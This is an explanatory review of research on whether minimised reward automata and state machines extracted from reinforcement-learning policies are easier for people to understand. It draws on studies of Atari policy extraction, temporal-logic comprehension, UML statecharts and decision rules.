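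Some lossless merges also produce a state that is hard to name. Suppose the robot earned a reward of 1 for bringing coffee to the office and also 1 for coming to the office after finding a water leak, with no further reward after either. Minimisation would merge "carrying coffee" with "has found a leak", just as it merges coffee with tea. The only accurate name for the merged state would be something like "due a reward at the office".

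Psychologists have studied a related habit called acquired equivalence, which *The development of acquired equivalence from childhood to adulthood* defines as increased generalisation between two dissimilar things that have previously led to similar outcomes. In *Generalization and False Memory in an Acquired Equivalence Paradigm*, people learned that two faces went with the same scene and that one of the faces also went with a second scene. They matched the other face with the second scene 73% of the time when the faces were physically related. When the faces were unrelated, they did so 44% of the time, which was not reliably different from the 50% expected by chance. The task used pairs of pictures, not stages of an activity, but if the pattern carries over, readers should find a state that combines coffee and tea more natural than one that combines coffee and a leak, although minimisation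 treats the two cases alike.

### Do people divide tasks by reward?

Research suggests that people choose subtasks based mainly on the layout of the environment and the effort of planning. In *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014) asked 40 people to learn the layout of a town with ten locations, each with exactly three neighbours. The participants learned which locations were next to each other but never saw a map. They then chose a place for a bus stop that would shorten later deliveries between random locations. The town had two halves joined by a single link, and the two locations at the ends of that link were the best choices. After adjusting for chance, people chose these bottlenecks first 4.4 times as often as the other locations.

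The bus stop may have prompted people to look for a central place, so Solway and colleagues ran two further experiments without it. In the first, ten people had to name any location on the shortest route between two places, and they strongly tended to name the bottleneck. In the second, 21 other people judged whether a location lay on the route, and they were quicker to judge correctly if it was at the boundary between the two halves. A fourth experiment used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Some problems had two equally short solutions, one of which crossed fewer boundaries between the puzzle's main regions. Of the 35 participants, 17 mostly took the solution with fewer crossings and seven mostly took the other.

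*Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on a much wider range of layouts. Its analysis covered 806 people, each of whom learned one of 30 networks of eight locations by making 30 journeys. They then said which location they would visit along the way, or set as a subgoal, on ten further journeys. The researchers' theory holds that a good subgoal keeps the route short and reduces the search needed to plan it. It predicted people's choices better than two rival theories of ideal subtasks. A simpler measure, how often a location lies on the shortest paths between all pairs of places, predicted them better still.

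Correa and colleagues' evidence is limited because it relies largely on what people reported, and the instructions suggested that setting subgoals might help. Still, people who more often reported subgoals had also taken somewhat shorter routes, so their reports seem to reflect real planning.

In both studies, the value of a subgoal depends on all the journeys a person might make. Reward equivalence depends on one reward function and ignores the effort of planning, so the two criteria may produce different stages.

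Rewards do seem to have some influence on how people group places. Tomov, Yagati and colleagues (2020), in *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, showed 174 people a map of ten gold mines. The mines formed three groups of neighbours, and all the mines in a group gave the same reward. After practising, people travelled between two mines by either of two equally long routes, one crossing a single boundary between groups and the other crossing two. On their first move, 102 people (59%) took the route with one boundary. The preference was modest, and it concerned neighbouring places with equal immediate rewards, whereas equivalent states in a reward automaton must match on all future rewards and need not be neighbours.

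Tomov and colleagues also found that practice changes how people group places. In one experiment, people practised journeys around a subway network that were chosen to group certain stops together. On a new journey, 53 of 78 people set off on the longer route, which crossed fewer boundaries between these groups. People who had practised on random journeys showed no preference for that route. Readers with different experience of a building might therefore expect different stages in the same reward automaton. For example, someone who had spent months handling only tea orders might well expect a state for tea.

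None of the three studies tested a reward that depended on earlier events, so they don't show directly whether people would merge coffee with tea. They are more informative about the locked-room task described by Wu and colleagues. Every successful route requires picking up the key, so that step is a bottleneck of the kind people chose as a subgoal. If those findings carry over, most people would name "get the key" as a subtask. Yet the minimal reward machine has no state for the key, and collecting more reward data would not add one.

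## What did researchers see when they compared minimised and unminimised machines?

Researchers at Oregon State University compared minimised and unminimised machines and found the unminimised ones easier to understand. Their machines described policies, which are an agent's rules for choosing actions, so each state had an action instead of a reward.

The merging step also applies to reward automata, because it works the same way whether the outputs are actions or rewards. The policy machines are less comparable to reward automata in size and labelling. Some had more than 2,000 states, and in the games their inputs were codes that a neural network had assigned to screen images, rather than names such as "coffee" or "office". They were therefore harder to read than the drink machine for reasons unrelated to minimisation.

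### Turning a network into a machine

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, started with recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. The memory is a list of continuous numbers, so there are no obvious states to draw. The researchers created some in four steps:

1. They ran a trained network and recorded its memory and its processed observation at every step.
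2. They trained two small networks, one for memories and one for observations, to compress each recording and then reconstruct it. The compressed version could contain only the values −1, 0 and 1.
3. They inserted these "quantised bottlenecks" into the original network. If its performance dropped, they trained it further to match its old choices.
4. They ran the result and listed every transition they saw. Each distinct compressed memory became a state of a Moore machine, and each distinct compressed observation became an input symbol.

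They then minimised the machine and merged any input symbols that always had the same effect.

The method worked well on artificial tasks with known answers. One task came in three versions, which required only the current observation, only memory, or both. The researchers tried four bottleneck sizes on each version, and 11 of the 12 minimal machines matched the true one. The exception had 50 states instead of 10.

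They also extracted machines for six Atari games. In Pong, machines with 373 to 383 states shrank to three or four and still won with the maximum score of 21. With the small machines, the researchers could see whether a policy used memory. In the three-state Pong machine, each input symbol led to the same state from every state, so the current image alone determined the action. The Freeway machine had one state and always moved up. The Bowling machines had 24 or 33 states but only one input symbol, so the policy ignored the screen and followed a fixed series of actions. Koul and colleagues point out that this was not obvious from watching the agent play. They had not yet tried to work out what the individual states meant in any game.

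### One state for very different screens

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that the minimal machines made it harder to understand the policies in more detail. Koul and Fern worked on both papers, so this criticism came partly from the method's inventors.

The researchers could not tell what the states were for, because a single state covered screens that a person would treat as different. In Ms. Pac-Man, one state covered a screen from early in the game with most of the rewards still to collect, one with no ghost nearby, one with a ghost very close, and one from near the end. In Boxing, one state covered both hitting the opponent and being hit.

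Danesh and colleagues therefore returned to the unminimised machines and simplified only the drawings, using four reductions:

- **Sequence:** a chain of states with no branches becomes a single arrow, labelled with its length.
- **Loop:** a loop that the machine goes round only once per visit becomes part of the chain.
- **Parallel:** several arrows between the same two states become one, labelled with the number of observations.
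- **Startup and termination:** periods at the start and end of a game in which actions have no effect become a single arrow. A person has to mark these periods.

The states left in the drawing are decision points, where the next state depends on the observation. The paper's main Pong example has one decision point, which the machine reached once per round before entering one of three loops. However, the paper's results table lists none or two, depending on the bottleneck size.

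To find out why, the researchers used a tool that highlights the parts of the image most responsible for the choice of branch. The images leading to two of the branches were almost identical. The ball's starting position differed slightly between odd and even rounds, and the network had learned a separate response to each position.

Danesh and colleagues then tested whether the choice mattered, using functional pruning. This removes the branches at a decision point one at a time, starting with the least used, and redirects the machine to the most common one. If the score stays within a set tolerance, the removal is permanent. Unlike the four reductions, pruning can change what the agent does. In Pong, it removed every branch but one without losing a point, so a fixed series of actions was enough to win. They compare the original policy to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes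 by checking whether the temperature is odd or even.

The researchers studied seven Atari games and three control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a two-part arm (Acrobot) and landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander). The table covers seven of the ten, at one of the two bottleneck settings they tried. It gives the number of states, with decision points in brackets. The scores are for the unminimised, pruned and minimal machines, in that order.

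| Task | Unminimised | Pruned | Minimal | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 384 (2) | 271 (0) | 4 (4) | 21, 21, 21 |
| Bowling | 630 (5) | 546 (0) | 4 (3) | 60, 60, 60 |
| Boxing | 1,274 (0) | 1,274 (0) | 19 (19) | 100, 100, 100 |
| Space Invaders | 1,700 (102) | 1,314 (0) | 30 (30) | 1,820, 1,820, 1,820 |
| CartPole | 7 (6) | 4 (2) | 3 (2) | 500, 500, 500 |
| Acrobot | 12 (9) | 4 (2) | 3 (3) | −77.1, −80.7, −80 |
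| Lunar Lander | 1,389 (249) | 1,321 (230) | 19 (19) | 204.9, 197.3, 147 |

The counts should be read with some caution because, for the other Acrobot setting, the paper lists 79 decision points in a machine with 42 states, which is impossible.

The effect of minimisation is clearest in Boxing. The unminimised machine has 1,274 states but no decision points, so it can be drawn as a straight line after the reductions. The minimal machine has 19 states, all of them decision points. It saves states by using the same one for many moments in the game, so it needs the observation to determine what comes next. This moves the complexity from the states to the arrows, and with 109 input symbols, the minimal machine's table has room for 2,071 entries.

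In Acrobot, Danesh and colleagues could clearly describe how the pruned machine worked, but not the minimal one, even after several attempts. The pruned machine mainly alternates between two states. One swings the arm up until it runs out of momentum, and the other pushes it back, helped by gravity. The minimal machine has one state fewer, but it has 11 input symbols instead of three and arrows between all its states.

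### Filling in the blanks

Both papers used a minimisation method that M. C. Paull and S. H. Unger published in 1959. It is for incompletely specified machines, whose tables have blank entries. Ebersole and Lecoq (1968), in *A Computer Program for Simplifying Incompletely Specified Sequential Machines*, describe it for circuit designers:

1. Compare every pair of states. If their outputs for some input contradict each other, the pair cannot merge. A blank contradicts nothing.
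2. For each remaining pair, find the pairs of states that the same inputs lead to. If any of those cannot merge, neither can the original pair. Repeat until nothing changes.
3. Combine the compatible pairs into larger groups, and choose groups that together cover every state and still lead consistently from one group to another.

Compatible states need not be equivalent. In Ebersole and Lecoq's six-state example, state 3 can merge with state 4 or state 6, but not both, because states 4 and 6 are incompatible. The program left such choices to its user, who made them by trial and error. Equivalent states never require this choice, because two states that are each equivalent to a third are also equivalent to each other.

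In Ebersole and Lecoq's example circuit, a blank stands for a transition that cannot occur, so it is safe to fill it with anything. But the table that Koul and colleagues built contains only the transitions they saw, so a blank may stand for one that hasn't happened yet.

A version of the drink task without tea shows the danger. Suppose nobody has recorded the robot picking up coffee while already carrying one or after a delivery:

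| Current state | coffee | office |
|---|---|---|
| start | carrying, 0 | start, 0 |
| carrying | | done, 1 |
| done | | done, 0 |

The states "start" and "done" both give 0 for the office, and "done" has no entry for coffee that could conflict with the one in "start". The method therefore fills the blank with "carrying, 0" and wrongly merges the two states, just as a learner with too few traces does.

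The policy machines probably had far more blanks. The Pong machine in the table above had 384 states and 369 input symbols, so its transition table had 141,696 entries. Even if every state had ten recorded transitions, more than 97% of the entries would be blank.

The blanks may also explain why the two papers describe Pong differently. Koul and colleagues concluded that the policy needed no memory, while Danesh and colleagues found that it needed no observations. Both teams used versions of the games without randomness, so a game could follow the same path every time. If each moment on that path has its own input symbol, the symbol is enough to determine the next action, and this is consistent with every recorded transition. The minimal machine then needs only one state per action. Pong had three actions, and the smallest machines had three states. Such a machine proves that the image is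 enough to choose actions along the recorded path, but it does not prove that the network ignores its memory. A count of the steps so far would also be enough, which is why a fixed series of actions wins too.

Bowling supports this explanation. In the first paper, the bottleneck gave every image the same symbol. The minimal machine therefore needed 24 or 33 states to keep track of time, and it was easy to see that it ignored the screen. In the second paper, one unminimised Bowling machine had 552 symbols. Its minimal version had only four states but 12 symbols, and it was less informative than the larger minimal machine in the first paper because the fixed series of actions was no longer visible.

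### Did minimisation change the policy?

Merging equivalent states should leave the score unchanged, apart from chance. The Atari scores were identical before and after minimisation, but they would probably have been identical after bad merges too, because a game that repeats the recorded path never reaches an entry that the method has filled in.

The control tasks are a better test because they involve chance. In Lunar Lander, the minimal machine scored 147 in one setting and 165 in the other, compared with 204.9 and 180.4 for the unminimised machine. Pruning deliberately removed some of the agent's choices, but the score fell by only about eight points in each setting. Acrobot scores also fell slightly after minimisation, while CartPole stayed at 500.

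The Lunar Lander results are what we would expect if wrongly filled entries sometimes sent the spacecraft the wrong way. They don't prove this, because the paper's results table gives no margins of error, and an unminimised machine must also respond somehow to new combinations. But even a reader who understood the 19-state machine perfectly would be understanding a policy that performed worse than the original.

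### How strong is the evidence about readability?

The evidence that the minimal machines were harder to read is weak. Danesh and colleagues, who were proposing the alternative, judged the drawings themselves and asked no one else to predict an action, find an error or describe a policy. Their intended readers were reinforcement learning researchers and advanced practitioners, so their impressions may not apply to other people.

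Others have nevertheless repeated the complaint as an established finding. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) write that minimisation can merge "semantically-distinct states" and make a machine harder to understand. Only 12 of the 49 papers in their survey included user studies. Milani and colleagues also warn that researchers treat the extracted machine as equivalent to the original agent, even though the agent works differently internally.

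The drawings differed in more than size. The preferred Pong drawing has one decision point, fewer than the minimal machine's three or four states. Both drawings leave out a great deal, but a sequence arrow keeps events in order, and a reader can expand it to see the states inside. Once states are merged, the reader can no longer tell which moments came first.

Pruning also complicates the comparison. The clearest explanations, for Acrobot and CartPole, came from machines that were both unminimised and pruned, so either could have helped. The researchers reported no machine that was pruned and then minimised, though such a machine might be quite readable. If pruning showed that a policy can ignore the screen, minimisation could merge all its input symbols into one, as in the first paper's Bowling machine.

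The Atari results may not extend to games with randomness. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) had warned that agents can get high scores in deterministic Atari games by memorising actions. It recommended "sticky actions", which sometimes make the game repeat the agent's previous action. Danesh and colleagues reply that a network won't necessarily learn a fixed series of actions just because a successful one exists. When they used a second learning algorithm, R2D2, pruning again removed every decision point in all seven games. In Atari games with randomness, however, different episodes had few states in common and the machines were sometimes hard to analyse. In Lunar Lander, at least 184 decision points remained after pruning. The researchers found that distance to the ground usually mattered most, but they struggled to describe the whole policy concisely.

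### Later work

Later researchers have continued to minimise, often for reasons unrelated to readers. *Program Machine Policy* (2023), however, extracts a state machine with the method of Koul and colleagues, including a minimising step, to make its policy more interpretable. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) builds on L*, an algorithm that learns a minimal machine directly from queries, so there is no larger machine to compare with it. The same is true of REMAP, and of JIRP when it uses a SAT solver.

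In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) want small machines because a computer can check them faster. Their method lets the user set the number of memory states, and on several large problems with randomness, three states were enough to perform almost as well as the neural network. Larger machines from a rival extraction method took up to six times as long to check. A three-state machine can still be hard to read, because one of the problems has about 158,000 possible observations and a full table for it would have about 474,000 rows.

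A maze task in *ALER* (2026) shows that even exact minimisation can remove information useful to a reader. An agent has to remember a cue and then choose a branch, but symbols called runes can reverse the correct choice. The researchers worked out the minimal automaton from the task's known rules, so they had no gaps in the data to fill. For four of the rune sets, the automaton stores only the combined effect of the cue and any reversal. A person looking at its current state could tell which branch was correct, but not which cue the agent had seen or whether a rune had reversed the correct choice.

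## Do people understand smaller machines and formulas better?

No published experiment appears to have compared how well people read a minimal reward automaton and a larger one with the same behaviour. The closest evidence comes from experiments on logical formulas, software state diagrams and decision rules, where size seems to affect people's speed more than their accuracy. People have the most trouble noticing that a specification allows something it shouldn't, which is the kind of error a reviewer of a learned reward most needs to catch.

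### Claims without readers

Researchers often describe automata as readable without testing any readers. Hammerschmidt, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting Finite Automata for Sequential Data*, set out the argument in most detail. They name four properties that help people interpret automata:

- A person can draw an automaton as a graph.
- Every step of the computation works the same way, so a person can check it by hand.
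- An automaton can generate example sequences, which show what it describes.
- The theory is well developed, and engineers already use automata to design systems.

None of these four properties requires a machine to have the fewest possible states. The drink machine has all four whether or not it merges "carrying coffee" with "carrying tea". Hammerschmidt and colleagues also hold that interpretation depends on what a model's user wants to know, and is not built into the model.

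Their evidence is a set of case studies. The most persuasive one concerns a state machine that other researchers had learned from a printer's control software. Although the drawing showed each state only as a dot, people who knew the software's design could pick out deadlocks, where the software gets stuck, as thinly connected groups of states at the edge. The inspection helped to reveal bugs that the developers hadn't known about. Specialists can therefore find real errors in a drawing of a learned automaton, but the case study doesn't show how many they missed or whether a smaller drawing would have helped.

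*Symbolic Task Inference in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues, 2024) calls the output of its DeepSynth method a "human-interpretable automaton". DeepSynth learns the automaton from an agent's exploration and uses it to guide further learning. Like JIRP, it first searches for an automaton with one state and adds states only when the search fails. It also forbids short event sequences that never occurred in the traces, which can force it to add states.

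In five of seven tasks based on the game Minecraft, the learned automaton had more states than the task needed. Collecting wood and bringing it to a craft table takes three states, but the learned automaton had six, with transitions for grass, iron and a second kind of table. Hasanbeig and colleagues say this does no harm, because the agent learns from its rewards to ignore the unhelpful routes. A person looking at the drawing doesn't have those rewards to show which routes matter. The experiments measured the size of the automata and how fast agents learned, but didn't test how well people could read the automata.

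In *Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning Using Hidden Markov Models*, Abate, Almulla and colleagues (2023) make the more specific claim that a person can verify that the learned task contains no misspecifications. They tested only how long their method took to run. Their theory shows why verification could be hard. If an agent always has to cross one kind of square to reach another, its experience cannot show whether the crossing is part of the task. A two-state automaton without the crossing and a three-state automaton with it both fit that experience. The smaller one is correct in this example, but a reader would need to know the intended task to tell.

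Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, searched one database for temporal logic papers from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 that claimed people could interpret formal specifications. Only three cited any social science to support the claim, and none of those used the findings in their methods. None of the 25 tested its specifications on anyone but its own authors. The review didn't cover automata in general, but the three automata papers above fit the same pattern.

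More recent work still treats simplicity as evidence of readability. *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026) learns formulas that describe the performance of mobile networks. It concludes that checks on complexity produced more interpretable formulas, but leaves the gap between formal specifications and operators' understanding to future work. Some studies do test people, such as *ReShap* (2026), in which 50 people looked at situations from Ms. Pac-Man and inferred which action a decision tree would choose. The researchers recorded accuracy, response time and trust, but they used only one tree, so the study cannot show whether a smaller one would have been easier to read.

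### Following one case

People can be very accurate when they apply a specification to a single case. Booth, Muise and Shah (2019), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, tested 25 people on written rules for driving on a highway, prioritising emergency patients and playing the hand game chopsticks. Each question described a situation and a rule, and the participant had to say whether the rule applied.

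The researchers wrote the rules in eight logically equivalent ways. Under one of their driving rules, a car should merge left in either of two cases: there is no vehicle to its left and one in front, or there is no vehicle to its left and one to its right. As in minimisation, the description can be shortened without changing the behaviour. In the shorter version, the car should merge left when there is no vehicle to its left and there is one in front or to its right.

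Each person answered 60 questions. Some rules came from deliberately faulty agents, so that people could not rely on common sense. On average, people were 92.6% accurate and took 32.5 seconds per question. Formula size predicted response time and confidence but had no detectable effect on accuracy. The subject of the rule predicted all three. In interviews, 17 people said the hand game was the hardest, and some blamed the arithmetic or keeping track of left and right.

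Accuracy was so high that size could make little difference. The researchers also dropped the two logical forms with the longest formulas from the main experiment, because people in pilot studies were unwilling to work through them. The result therefore applies to statements short enough that people will read them.

Booth and colleagues found no detectable advantage in accuracy, speed or confidence for disjunctive normal form, which lists alternatives and the conditions that each requires. They had expected people to do best with this form, and many researchers assume that it is easy to read. Negation seemed to matter more. Accuracy depended on whether a rule negated whole groups of conditions, as in "none of the following". This result was statistically borderline, and because the researchers tested eight factors against three measures, about one such result would be likely by chance. However,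 23 of the 25 participants said that "none of" was particularly hard, which supports the result.

### Checking every case

Siu and colleagues gave people the harder task of deciding whether a specification guaranteed success. They used signal temporal logic, in which formulas put limits on measured quantities over time. For example, G[470,491](z < 1.69) means that z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491.

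The 62 participants saw the starting position for a game of capture the flag on a grid, along with a specification for the blue team's movements. To win, blue had to avoid the red players, who never moved, then reach a flag and bring it home. Participants chose one of three answers:

- Every plan that meets the specification wins.
- No plan can meet the specification.
- Some plan meets the specification but lets blue lose.

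Each person judged 30 cases and earned more money for more correct answers. The average score was 13.6 correct answers, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would have given about 10. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always chose the first answer would have scored about 15, slightly better than the participants' average.

People were biased towards approving specifications. They were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about those that let blue lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have searched for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. But one such plan doesn't show that a specification is valid, because another plan that meets it may lose.

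People who rated themselves as more familiar with formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems) tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.28. The 13 people with the most familiarity were highly confident, and no less so when they were wrong.

The formulas contained 17 to 49 symbols and had two to four levels of nesting. Neither measure significantly predicted accuracy, although errors rose slightly with both. This is only weak evidence that size doesn't matter, because the range was narrow and Siu and colleagues think stronger influences may have hidden an effect. The experiment also didn't compare short and long versions of the same specification, whereas Booth and colleagues did so for their rules.

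Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. The format made no significant difference to accuracy. Unfamiliar symbols cannot fully explain the low scores, because the English version had none.

In a follow-up experiment, reported in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to teach people to do better through active learning, a standard teaching method in which people work through the material themselves. People still found the task difficult.

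The gap between 92.6% and 45% shows that success at applying a specification to one situation is poor evidence that someone can approve the whole specification. The gap doesn't isolate the effect of having to check every case, because the experiments also used different logics and numbers of possible answers.

People can also read a reward function without being able to predict the behaviour it will produce. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), participants had to select reward functions that would improve an agent's policy. When they saw only the functions, 55% did no better than chance. Most did better when they also had a visual aid and a score for how well each function matched a set of preferences. Three participants chose correctly every time without this help, so the functions alone contained enough information. The study did not use reward automata, but a reader of a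 reward automaton also has to predict behaviour from rewards.

### What people misread in temporal logic

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied linear temporal logic, a simpler notation whose formulas describe the order of events without specifying times. They became interested when a robotics researcher made a mistake while explaining the logic in a talk and nobody in the audience noticed. Their four rounds of surveys covered 90 students, another 57 students, 29 researchers who had used the logic before, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud.

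The surveys tested three skills: translating a formula into English, translating English into a formula, and deciding whether a given sequence satisfied a formula. People made errors in all three, but most often when writing formulas. For example, "x holds after one or more steps" is written X(F(x)), where X means "in the next state" and F means "at some point". If someone writes only F(x), the formula also accepts sequences in which x holds only at the start.

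People can misread a formula when its words also have everyday meanings. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the everyday meaning of "until" with its meaning in linear temporal logic. In the logic, "no cookie until the homework is done" requires the homework to be done at some point and forbids a cookie before then. It doesn't guarantee a cookie afterwards, though an English speaker might expect one.

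Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers about sequences and found signs of the same bias towards approval. Participants generally did better than those in the capture-the-flag experiment, but in one round they weren't reliably right about sequences that violated the formula. The comparison is imperfect because these participants had all studied the logic and had two possible answers instead of three.

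Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, extended the surveys to a version of the logic for sequences that end, as most reinforcement learning episodes do. They again found mistakes, even among experts.

Older experiments with Z, a language for specifying software, also suggest that understanding a specification takes more than knowing the notation. In one that Siu and colleagues review, students on a specification course recognised symbols correctly 89% of the time, but interpreted logical implications correctly 79% of the time and incomplete operations only 63% of the time. In another, trained computer scientists sometimes reasoned informally when a specification referred to real things, instead of working out its logical meaning.

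### Two diagrams of the same behaviour

Software engineers have run experiments on statecharts, which look much more like reward automata. A statechart is a state machine diagram in UML, a standard set of notations for software design. It can include composite states, which are boxes drawn around several related states. An arrow that leaves the box applies to every state inside. In the drink machine, drawing a box around "carrying coffee" and "carrying tea" would replace the two office arrows with one, while still showing both states.

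A diagram with composite states and one without them can describe the same behaviour, so comparing the two is useful here. In earlier experiments, Marcela Genero, José Cruz-Lemus and their colleagues found that several structural measures of a statechart were early indicators of how well people would understand it, but the number of composite states apparently had no influence. These results cannot settle whether minimising a machine makes it easier to understand, since a diagram with more parts may also describe a more complicated system.

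Cruz-Lemus, Genero and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating the Effect of Composite States on the Understandability of UML Statechart Diagrams*, therefore compared equivalent diagrams with and without composite states. Each student saw a diagram of a cash machine and a diagram of a phone call, only one of which had composite states. Students answered six questions about each diagram, such as which state the system would reach after certain events, or what the shortest sequence between two states was. The researchers measured efficiency as the number of correct answers divided by the time taken.

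| University | Students | Experience with statecharts | Efficiency with composite states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murcia | 55 | a full software engineering course | 58% higher than without |
| Alicante | 178 | mostly a few months, without composite states | 17% lower than without |

The researchers attribute the reversal to experience, which is plausible, but they didn't assign experience at random, and the two groups came from different universities. Efficiency combines accuracy and speed, so the figures don't show whether students made fewer mistakes or answered faster. The researchers also removed outliers, including 18 of the 178 results for composite states at Alicante.

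Later experiments weakened the case for composite states. In *Assessing the understandability of UML statechart diagrams with composite states*, Cruz-Lemus, Genero and colleagues (2009) combined five experiments whose participants included both students and professionals. The overall results were inconclusive. Composite states seemed to help people acquire knowledge from the diagrams, but the researchers doubted that composite states helped people understand or remember the diagrams.

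These experiments kept the behaviour fixed and still found differences of up to 58%, in opposite directions for different readers. The diagrams at the two universities were of the same kind, so counting states or arrows cannot predict both results. A measure of readability would have to account for what readers already know.

### Long rules, new concepts and tables

Experiments on decision rules give clearer evidence that complexity makes them harder for people to use. Lage and colleagues separately varied the length of an explanation, the number of new concepts it introduced and how often it repeated terms. The effects were consistent across measures, subject areas and tasks.

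An earlier version of the work, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), describes six experiments with 100 people each. The analysis excluded people who failed the practice questions, which left 88 people for the recipe questions and 73 for the medical questions in the experiments on length. The findings therefore describe readers who had already learned the format, and may not apply to people seeing it for the first time.

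Merging states shortens an automaton's description but can create an unfamiliar concept, such as "due a reward at the office". No experiment has measured whether length or new concepts matter more to readers of automata.

A long explanation can also be worse than none. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), people learned to recognise winning positions in a game, some with help from rules that a program had learned. For a simpler kind of position, the rules led to better written explanations. For a more complex kind, seeing the rule harmed comprehension. Written out in full, that rule had a size of seven, above the researchers' assumed limits of two for people from mixed backgrounds and four for students. But the positions were also more complex, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the rule's length.

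Format may also matter. As Booth and colleagues recount, Huysmans and colleagues (2011) asked 51 non-experts to interpret models for assessing credit applications. Tables did better than decision trees or rules on a combination of accuracy, speed and confidence. Two other studies, both with experts, favoured trees over rules, but one of them, by Allahyari and Lavesson (2011), measured only how understandable people thought the models were.

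Asking people which form they prefer is a poor substitute for testing their performance. Siu and colleagues' participants tended to prefer English text to formulas and trees, but they were no more accurate with it. Most of the people Booth and colleagues interviewed chose one of the two conventional logical forms as the easiest, but neither form improved their results. If people say they like a smaller automaton, the designer still has to find out whether they understand it.

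### What carries over to reward automata

A difference of one or two states probably matters little for predicting rewards. To predict the rewards for a sequence of four events, a reader looks up four entries in the drink machine's table, whether the table has three rows or four. Finding the right row takes longer in a large table, so size should affect speed first, as it did with logical statements. None of the experiments compared anything like a four-state machine with a 384-state one, so they don't show how many states readers can manage.

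The type of machine might matter as much as the number of states. *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees* (2024) argues that Mealy machines are easier to read than Moore machines because each transition shows both the observation and the resulting action. A reader of a Moore machine has to combine the labels on transitions and states. The same argument would favour reward machines, which put rewards on transitions, but it also needs to be tested on readers.

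Simplifying a drawing can make its labels harder to read. In the minimal drink machine, an arrow loops back to "start" when the robot visits the office empty-handed. If the machine had many more events, a designer might replace a long list of them on that arrow with "neither coffee nor tea". This would shorten the label but introduce the kind of negation that people found difficult.

Some problems with temporal logic may not carry over to automata. Someone reading a formula with "until" has to remember what the operator says about later events, whereas an automaton has a state for what happens next. Familiar names can still mislead, as the Z experiments suggest. One of the three-state machines that fitted the drink traces had a state called "done", but picking up coffee in that state led back to "start". A reader relying on the name would assume that the robot could earn nothing more.

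The bias towards approval is the most worrying finding for anyone reviewing a smallest consistent automaton, because any mistake in such a machine must lie outside the sample. In the machine just described, a reader who follows one delivery sees the correct reward and may stop there. Fewer states mean fewer entries to check, nine instead of twelve in the drink example, but this helps only if the reader checks them all.

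Siu and colleagues propose asking people to choose between several specifications and showing them example behaviour, although they haven't tested either idea. Both would suit reward learning, where there is often more than one smallest machine. For the two remaining drink machines, a program could present the events coffee, office, coffee, coffee, office. One machine gives no reward for the last visit and the other gives 1. The reviewer would only have to judge whether the robot deserves a reward for that visit, without finding the sequence or reading either machine.

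## Which readability penalties and constraints have been tried?

Researchers have tried penalising transitions between states, encouraging machines to settle in a final state, and forbidding certain connections. These measures can tidy a diagram, and some can undo a mistaken merge. But none of the penalties described here encourages a learner to keep "carrying coffee" and "carrying tea" as separate states. Keeping them separate requires information about the subtasks or about the people who will read the machine.

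### Minimising something other than states

A SAT solver has no preference among the machines that fit the sample. To choose between them, a learner can use mixed-integer linear programming instead, which looks for the solution with the lowest cost:

cost = errors on the data + w × penalty

The designer chooses the penalty and its weight, w. The designer can also cap the number of states, add it to the objective, or minimise it first and use the penalty only to break ties. A hard constraint is stricter than a penalty because it rules out any machine that violates it, however well that machine does otherwise.

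*Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (Lage, Ross and colleagues, 2018) treats such penalties as priors. A prior, p(M), expresses how strongly the designer favours a model M before seeing the data X. The learner looks for the model that maximises p(X | M) × p(M), where p(X | M) measures how well the model fits the data. If a learner accepts only machines consistent with the data, p(X | M) is the same for all of them, so the choice between them depends only on the prior.

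### DISC: simpler machines for better predictions

Shvo, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Sequence Classification via Discrete Optimization*, used this approach in a system called DISC. It learns to label sequences rather than to reward them. For example, it predicts which goal a player is pursuing from the player's actions so far. For each label, DISC learns a DFA that should accept the sequences with that label and reject the rest. It limits the DFA to five or ten states, depending on the dataset, and minimises a cost with three parts:

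- **Errors:** DISC counts wrong answers after every prefix, not just at the end, so a DFA that decides early costs less.
- **Transitions:** each combination of a state and an event that leads to a different state adds to the cost.
- **Time before a final decision:** DISC sets aside two absorbing states, one accepting and one rejecting, which the machine can never leave. Each prefix that ends outside them adds to the cost.

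The last two parts make the machine simpler, but Shvo and colleagues added them to prevent overfitting. On most datasets, they tried 11 weights for the transition penalty and kept the one that gave the best predictions on held-out sequences, which may not be the one that makes the machine easiest to read.

They compared DISC with several other methods, including an automaton learner called DFA-FT. The table gives the percentage of sequences that each method labelled correctly after seeing the whole sequence, and the average number of states in its DFAs.

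| Dataset | DISC, % correct | DFA-FT, % correct | DISC, states | DFA-FT, states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal Island (goals in an educational game) | 78 | 46 | 3.9 | 166.6 |
| StarCraft (types of computer player) | 43 | 38 | 8.8 | 170.4 |
| ALFRED (household tasks) | 99 | 94 | 5.1 | 26.8 |
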